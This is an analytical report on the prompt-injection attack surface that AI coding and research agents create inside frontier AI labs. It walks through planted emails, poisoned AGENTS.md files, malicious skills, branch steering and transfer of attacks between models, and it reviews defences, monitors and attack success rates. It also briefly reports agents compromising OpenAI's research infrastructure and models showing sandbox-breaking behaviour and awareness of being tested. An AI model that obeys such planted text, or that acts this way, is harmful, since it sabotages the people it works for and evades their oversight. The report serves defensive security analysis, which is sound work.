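# Attack surface added by AI agents that run a frontier AI project

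## What frontier AI projects hand to agents, and what a saboteur wants

A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models, together with its staff, code, data and computing clusters. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each run one. Both now leave much of their programming, and a growing part of their research, to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files and call services to complete a task. The industry body Frontier Model Forum noted in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition, but its own working description is similar. A coding agent is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software, either on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases code.

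To do this work, an agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a service who is asking and what they may do. It also has to read text, much of it written by strangers. Together these enlarge the project's attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can feed something into a system or get something out of it. The characteristic attack is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because models don't firmly separate instructions from data. Injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, a document or a tool's output rather than from the user. In the Forum's example, hidden text in an email directs the recipient's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. An agent that uses its legitimate access to carry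 out an outsider's wishes in this way is called a hijacked agent. Inside an AI project, a hijacked agent could have access to a training cluster.

### How much of the work agents do

Code is the easiest thing to count. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The figure is the share of lines merged to production, that is, accepted into the software the company actually runs, that its records can attribute to Claude. Before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the number conservative, because its attribution records have gaps and because some of the remaining lines also came from automatic tools. Its executives had earlier claimed 90% or more in public, a count that takes in scripts and experimental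 code. The AI safety group Redwood Research disputed an early version of that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This newer figure can't safely be compared with the earlier 80%, because the prospectus doesn't define "contribution", as Infobae pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The word could mean a line, a single change or a bundle of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose in the filing how much of the code reaches production without human edits, and it warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

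Research is harder to count. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that grades its research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No measured area had reached full autonomy. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to grade AI's work.

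According to the same post, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. The count may be a poor measure of the work in progress, because agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to another set of company figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* This waiting reduces the agents' usefulness to an attacker by less, since a waiting agent may well keep its credentials.

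OpenAI measures effort instead. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. "Researcher" in these statistics covers anyone in the research organisation, including infrastructure builders and project managers.

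The companies that sell these agents reported all of this themselves. One partial outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the speed-up on Anthropic's own benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with high uncertainty. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

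The direction of all these figures is clear enough. For security, the exact percentages matter much less than which credentials the agents hold and whose text they read while holding them, and none of the figures measures either.

### What each job needs, and what comes in with it

The agents' needs follow largely from their jobs. A careful project would grant them less than the middle column lists, and a hurried one much more.

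| Daily work | Access an agent needs | Outside material that comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Reading research | Web browsing, the project's own notes and results for comparison | Papers, web pages, public code and datasets |
| Writing training code | Permission to read and change the codebase, a machine for running tests | Open-source libraries and their documentation, bug reports, instruction files (standing orders for coding agents) that come with copied code |
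| Launching training runs | Credentials for the system that schedules jobs, access to training data and saved copies of the model | Datasets, ready-made software environments, models from other developers |
| Managing clusters | Commands on live machines, logs, settings, power to stop and restart jobs | Vendors' drivers and updates, error messages that repeat text from other programs |
| Running evaluations | The model under test, the questions and answers, the scoring code, the record of results | Public benchmarks, outside testers' tasks, whatever the tested model writes |
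| Releasing software | The build pipeline, credentials for publishing, keys that vouch for a release | Software packages, proposed changes and problem reports from the public |

Managing clusters may be the most exposed of these jobs. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer assigned Claude to the live incident with little more than some text for context and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and isolated the debugging flag that was causing the crashes. It finished in about two hours, when the work would normally take two to three days. This depended on broad access, and an agent with enough authority to find and fix a harmful setting across a cluster would presumably have enough to introduce one if a saboteur were controlling it.

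Agents are also moving toward this kind of work. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research, using an Epoch AI classification that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. That category has since grown, but technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose notably by August, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This saves everybody time, but it probably also means that fewer people look into odd behaviour in the infrastructure.

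Code review is also shifting to AI. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they merge, and the company describes human review as a new bottleneck. The reviewer is a defence, but it is also another model that reads text an outsider may have influenced.

### What an attacker wants

Theft is the most familiar aim. The thief wants a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code or research results, and the project keeps working afterwards. Theft requires permission to read the data and a way to send it out. Practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to bar any agent from having all three at once.

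That rule fits theft better than sabotage, which is deliberate action to delay, corrupt or destroy a project's work. A saboteur may not need to get anything out. An agent that reads a poisoned document and can change a training configuration is dangerous even with no outgoing connection. The Forum's account of tools allows for this, since it bases a tool's risk on what the tool can modify as well as on what data it can reach and whether it can communicate outside.

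Delay is probably the easiest kind of sabotage to cause, because crashed jobs, drifting settings and frequent hardware failures also happen by accident. The victim's own caution can add to the delay. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, with no outside saboteur involved, it temporarily shut down the service on which training ran. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. When it restricted work on its Astra model that August, computing allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increases in other work offset about 85% of the drop. A saboteur might delay one particular model by provoking such restrictions, but delaying the whole project would be harder.

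Silent corruption is the most ambitious aim. The attacker alters training data, code or weights so that the finished model is weaker than it should be, or behaves badly in circumstances the attacker has chosen. The attacker could instead corrupt the model's evaluations, which may lead the project to release an unsafe model or shelve a sound one. Both approaches require the ability to make changes and then go undetected for a long time. Agents already do both kinds of work. Business Standard reported from Anthropic's IPO filing that the company increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data and to automate evaluations and safety audits. The filing also warned investors that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That warning concerns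 flaws in general, and a saboteur would design a flaw to escape detection.

Finally, destruction means deleting code or saved models, or damaging equipment. It is quick, and the victim notices it. How much the victim loses depends mostly on whether the hijacked agent's credentials give access to the backups.

The best-known argument for why a state would sabotage a rival's AI project, as well as steal from it, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that if a state racing to build AI far beyond human ability loses control of the system, its rivals' survival is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to them. Either way, the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The paper calls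 the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it because sabotage is relatively easy. Other strategists dispute whether the threat would hold or keep the peace. The paper ranks the possible moves from least to most escalatory: espionage, then theft of weights and covert attacks that degrade training, then open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply and deletion of code, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. It argues that covert attacks would benefit because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

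For the covert rungs, the paper lists insiders, willing or extorted, who tamper with weights or data, and hackers who quietly degrade a training run. An outsider can try to hijack an agent through a document it reads, and a hijacked agent has an insider's access. The problem is most serious for a national project (a frontier AI project that a state runs, funds or protects), because rival states would have the strongest motive to attack it.

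Automation also helps the defenders. A project that needs fewer people has fewer people for a foreign service to bribe or threaten, and agents can watch other agents at a scale that no security team could match. Anthropic has said that an automated monitor checks every action of its research and engineering agents before execution. Mint reported that in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, while a second system, which checks activity afterwards, sent about 50 cases a week to humans. These figures don't show how much got past the monitors. For a national project, the question is whether handing its work to agents opens more routes for sabotage than AI defences close. That depends on how often an outsider can steer a defended agent, and on how much that agent can access before something stops it.

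## Why an agent can be steered by the text it reads

### One stream of text

An agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and then tool results, such as web pages, files, and test output, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it, and the software runs some of the predicted text as commands. Labels in the sequence can mark who wrote which part, and developers train models to respect them. But the model follows the user's instructions and treats a web page only as information because of learned behavior alone.

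SQL injection, a flaw in older software, looks similar. It occurs when a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into the command's text. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can then get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the input separate, so the database treats the input as a value, whatever it contains.

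Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The piece argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions from the right source, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can keep rewording the text.

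The same month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) took a similar view of the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. It describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. In one attack OpenAI found in its own testing, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI expects to keep making such attacks harder and more expensive.

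Neither statement is a proof. Both concern language models as companies now build them, and someone may yet design one that keeps instructions separate from data. Reasoning from the models' design also shows only that hostile text can work, not how often it does. Measured success rates range from almost zero to most attempts, depending on the agent and the attacker's effort.

### The confused deputy

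Security engineers named the underlying problem, the confused deputy, decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and had permission to save them in a system directory. That permission also covered the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. A set of university lecture notes, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, spells out the attack. A customer who has no permission to write to the billing file names it as the place for debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the file, and because it may, the compiler overwrites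 the bills.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with less privilege misleads into using its authority for them. Coding agents fit this description closely, because they run with the developer's permissions while a model chooses which files and commands to use, and a stranger's text can influence that choice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces every attack on agents' tools in a collection of 116 papers to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives an outsider's text the trust it should give the person it works for. Chu sorted the papers without a second reader to check the classifications, so the claim that every attack has this cause deserves some caution, but the pattern is what one would expect from the agents' design.

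An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. One rule that follows came out of an online exchange between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". When an agent processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads bug reports from the public could then do no more than a member of the public. The rule is good, but a frontier AI project would struggle to follow it. An agent that manages a cluster reads logs full of text from other people's software, and dropping its privileges each time would stop it from changing settings on live machines, which is what makes it useful.

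### The lethal trifecta and sabotage

The lethal trifecta, Willison's rule of thumb about data theft, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised users to avoid this combination entirely. He usually recommends removing the way to send data out, because that reduces usefulness the least.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does roughly this by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI warns on its help page, quoted in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". Someone guarding secrets can accept that risk, but it matters more where sabotage is a concern, because a saboteur's whole aim may be to change the agent's behaviour.

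An agent that cleans public web text for a training set may work inside a closed network, with no secrets and no way to send anything out. It then meets only one of the trifecta's three conditions, but a page in the dataset might still cause it to discard certain documents or alter others, which would make the finished model worse.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison wrote that the trifecta covers only the theft of data, and he welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state (alter something outside the agent) or communicate externally. An agent may have no more than two of these in one session unless a human supervises it or some other reliable check is in place.

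This covers sabotage better, but it could still miss the data-cleaning agent if the agent's team didn't consider public text sensitive. Willison soon raised much the same objection in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, noting that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to anything private.

One of Meta's worked examples, a coding agent that can access and change production systems, is close to what frontier projects run. Meta's solution is to keep out untrusted text by filtering everything the agent reads by author, with human review for material that the filter blocks by mistake. That should protect against sabotage as well as theft, but a research agent that can't read outside papers, libraries or datasets can't do much of its job. Meta also suggests that an agent could browse the internet first, then give up external communication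 before using internal systems. This protects secrets, but any hostile page the agent had read would still be in its context and could lead it to commit sabotage unless it also gave up the power to make changes.

### Repetition, and copies that fail together

A defence that works almost every time may still be too weak for a project with thousands of agents. Let *p* be the probability that a hostile text succeeds in one reading, and let *n* be the number of independent readings. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

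1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 100 readings it is just under 10%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Only readings of planted text count towards *n*, and they should be a tiny fraction of everything the agents read. But if the attacker gets a line into the documentation of a popular software library, agents in a project the size of Anthropic's, which runs about 30,000 at once, might read it a thousand times fairly quickly.

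Tests of ordinary size can't rule out a *p* this small. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts by an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, had succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most requests for human approval. If the true success rate were 0.1% and the attempts independent, all 720 would still fail about 49% of the time. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they provide less information than attempts in 720 separate scenarios would. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. He has long held that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

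The formula assumes that readings succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue for agents. Copies of one model share the same weights, and usually much the same standing instructions and tools, so a text that hijacks one copy will tend to hijack others. Suppose that one hostile text in a hundred exploits a real weakness in the model and works in 10% of readings, while the other ninety-nine never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%. If 1,000 copies read the same text, drawn at random from this pool, the chance that at least one is hijacked is only about 1%, compared with 63% under independence. But when the text does work, it hijacks about 100 agents, so the expected number of hijacked agents is one, the same as under independence.

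An attacker therefore gains much more from trying a new text than from showing a failed one to more copies, which adds almost nothing. Trying a hundred different texts, each widely read, brings the chance of at least one success back to about 63%. Anyone who can use the same model can search in private for a text that works before attacking the project. If the project runs an unreleased model, the attacker would have to practise on a public one and hope that the attack carries over.

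The evidence is mixed on whether text that steers one model would also steer another. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned instruction files worked on two coding tools and across several underlying models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. It attributes this to a design the tools share, in which instructions and outside text arrive in one stream. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has tuned to fool a model, transferred poorly between dissimilar models. Perhaps ordinary persuasive text transfers even where tuned inputs don't. Either way, a project that uses one model both to do the work and to monitor it risks having the same text steer both, and could reduce that risk by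 using a different model as the monitor.

Shared weaknesses also help the defender. A hundred agents misbehaving at once are easier to notice than one, so a saboteur who wants to corrupt work unnoticed would have to target fewer agents than one who only wants to delay it. Repairs also reach every copy. After its testing found the new attacks on Atlas, OpenAI retrained the model and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

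### Defences by design

If the model can't reliably reject a hostile instruction, the software around it can limit the instruction's effects. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

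Suppose the user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. A hostile line in the notes could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a second email, because the program was complete before anything opened the notes. (Outside data can still decide which branch of the program runs, if the planner wrote branches.)

CaMeL gives substantial protection, at least within one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which agents delegate work to other agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. But the paper also presents an attack that works even though each agent is individually secure. An orchestrating agent, which assigns work to the others, summarised a database of job applicants and passed the summary to a messaging agent as part of its instructions.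 The summary contained a hostile line from the database, and the messaging agent's planner, which trusts whatever its user tells it, planned an email to an outside address. A revised version, which passes outside data between agents through a separate channel, reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. Frontier projects that chain agents together would need a similar safeguard.

All of those runs left CaMeL's security policies switched off. In the tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model without the policies. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but there was a "utility collapse". These results probably differ from those of the runs above because the attacks were different. The split between models stops an outsider from adding new actions, but the policies have to catch misuse of actions already in the plan.

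The loss of usefulness varies with the task and the model. On newly generated test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but scored only 27.5% for usefulness. PromptArmor, a simpler defence that gives no hard guarantee, allowed 7.5% of attacks and scored 90%. CaMeL is also expensive to run. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that, compared with an undefended agent, it needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for a typical task. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink with more capable models, which is encouraging for projects that have the best ones.

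Research is still an awkward fit for CaMeL and similar designs, because the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to foresee the possible screens, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. They note that this family of designs struggles when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. This happens when an agent follows a library's installation guide, reproduces a method from a public paper or traces an error through a cluster. CaMeL's threat model excludes at least one such case, a payment that follows the directions in a document.

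In another attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false information sends the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. Their example is an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. In a research cluster, a false log entry might send a maintenance agent down the branch that restarts a healthy job. If the quarantined model misreports an experiment's results, the project can reach the wrong conclusion even though every tool call looks normal.

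A second approach comes from Hardy, who concluded from the compiler episode that computers needed capabilities, which are permissions tied to particular resources. The compiler would hold one permission for its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging file, and it couldn't confuse the two. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies a version of this to coding agents in a system called CapScope. Before CapScope opens any file, a model proposes the permissions the task will need, based only on the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a fixed limit. Each agent then gets a share of those permissions for its part of the job, and the software checks every tool call against them.

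In CapScope's main example, poisoned test output contains an instruction to change a signing key, the secret a program uses to show that its logins are genuine. The instruction targets an ordinary source file, so a list of forbidden commands wouldn't catch it. Under CapScope, the agent that runs the tests reads the instruction but can't edit source files, a job left to another agent that hasn't read it.

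Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small repair jobs, with 75 runs per arrangement. The attack succeeded in 47 runs with no restrictions, in 46 with a standard list of forbidden actions, in 33 with permissions that fitted the task but were shared by all agents, and in 3 with CapScope. CapScope completed 68 repairs, against 72 with no restrictions, but the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the CapScope runs, but it usually lacked permission to carry it out. The three attacks that succeeded under CapScope all came through AGENTS.md, the instruction file that the agent loads automatically.

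The tests used small Python projects and a single inexpensive model, so the results may not carry over to a frontier project's codebase. Guessing the permissions in advance should also be harder for open-ended research than for a known bug, and even in these tests two repairs failed because the initial guess left out a permission the job needed. CapScope also does not stop an injection that misuses a permission the agent legitimately holds. For example, an agent that tunes training runs must be able to edit their settings, and a saboteur who steers that agent may not need any other permission.

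## What controlled attack tests on agents have measured

Researchers plant hostile text in material that an agent will read, then report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

### A public competition

Gray Swan AI, a security firm that tests AI models, ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Anthropic proposed the contest, and several developers whose models were tested helped design it, although contestants saw only anonymised model names.

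In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Some coding scenarios used copies of TRL and veRL, open-source libraries for training language models, so they were unusually close to a frontier project's daily work. The attacker controlled one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly reach, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change.

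An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second. In one scenario, a marketing email made the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent messages. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might instead insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. Because attacks usually had to be concealed, the contest is more relevant to silent corruption than a test that counts only harmful actions.

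Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lowest because those scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

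These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could test a text on the agent, read the response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and about 12.8% of those succeeded. The contest also favoured attackers, who saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off their usual filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

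### Attacks that carry over to other models

A saboteur who can practise only on public models needs attacks that also work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5.

Attacks transferred mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. On Opus 4.5, attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked, those that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked 1–5% of the time, and only those that had beaten the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked more than 10% of the time. If a project's internal model resists injection better than any public model, it should therefore resist most attacks developed on public models, though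 perhaps not all.

One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single contestant wrote all of them.

### Instructions that persist

In the contest, the attacker had one text and the agent had one turn to respond. Coding agents also reload instruction files at the start of each session, so a hostile line in such a file can affect what the agent does much later, during unrelated work. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this delayed attack along with ordinary injection. Its system uses a language model to invent the user's task, the attack, and the simulated files and websites around it, for less than $0.10 per successful attack.

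Thirty of the cases were standard injections, in which the agent reads hostile text and acts on it in the same session. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed seven of them (23.3%) when running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code failed five (16.7%) when running Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference is too small to rank the products. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for Codex alone runs from about 12% to 41%.

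Li and colleagues measured two stages of persistent attacks separately. In the planting stage, the agent starts with clean files and encounters outside content designed to make it write a hostile instruction into its own instruction file or install a malicious skill (a reusable package of instructions and scripts). In the triggering stage, the hostile material is already in place, and the researchers test whether the agent acts on it during a later task.

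| Stage | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Planting in the instruction file (AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Planting a malicious skill | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Planting, both together | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| Triggering, both together | 65.0% | 21.7% |

These rates are higher than those for standard injection, except for planting a skill in Claude Code, perhaps because adding a line to a notes file looks routine. Once the line is there, the agent treats it as a standing instruction.

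Li and colleagues tested the two stages separately. If the stages were independent, about 42% of attempts on Codex and 6% on Claude Code would succeed at both. These estimates are rough. A planted line has another chance to work in every new session, which raises the risk, but a person reviewing changes to the file might delete it first.

The system also kept only attacks that had already succeeded against a trial agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rates therefore measure how often such attacks also work on Codex and Claude Code, and an average hostile document would presumably succeed less often. Claude Code completed only about half of its legitimate tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to its doing less of the work it was given.

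### What the developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. It also states that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Apart from that, the figures for Opus 5 are a reasonable guide to Opus 5.5.

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from an external benchmark built by Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time when allowed 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. The benchmark had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space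 Lab, 2026). If each of the 15 attempts against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time. A lower rate, like the 2.0% observed, would be expected if some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Space Lab reports that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model with thinking on, and in none of 129 scenarios with product safeguards added. The safeguards scan what the model reads for injections, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they run. Zero successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the result as a possible solution.

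OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 using GPT-Red, an attacking model it built and trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. The GPT-5.6 model Sol failed about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks, the kind an agent inside an AI project mostly faces, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sibling Terra and 2.94% against Luna. GPT-6 Astra has since replaced Sol as the company's flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

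Test results for the newest models also call for caution, because a model that recognises a staged attack might resist it better than a real one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it disclosed that both had said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

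### From fixed lists to attackers that adapt

Early tests mostly used fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives an agent simulated tasks with tools and places hostile instructions in the tools' output. It was a standard test for early agents, but Li and colleagues found that at most 1% of its attacks now succeed against either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI likewise considers the commonly used tests saturated for its latest models.

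A defence with a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks may only be able to stop the attacks on that list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker submits a text, observes what the agent does and changes the wording in response. Software can repeat this thousands of times. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. According to Dziemian and colleagues, such attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Developers now use adaptive attackers themselves. Anthropic, for example, tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns as it goes.

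Developers also train models against these attacks, broadly by showing a model many documents with injected instructions and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before wider release. Such training seems to matter more than general ability. Across the models in the Gray Swan contest, the correlation between scores on a hard science exam and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. But training doesn't guarantee much by itself. SecAlign, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injection, was in the contest's generally weaker open-weight group.

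Attack success rates have fallen on tests that stayed the same, as in the drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In adaptive coding attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, the rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's system card. But newer models aren't always more robust. The personal website cozypet, citing an earlier card, reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 9.6% of the time within 100 attempts, up from 6.0% for Opus 4.7. A frontier project that moves its agents to each new model would have to repeat the tests every time. Its researchers may also run unfinished versions that haven't yet been trained to resist these attacks.

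### Why the rates can't be ranked against each other

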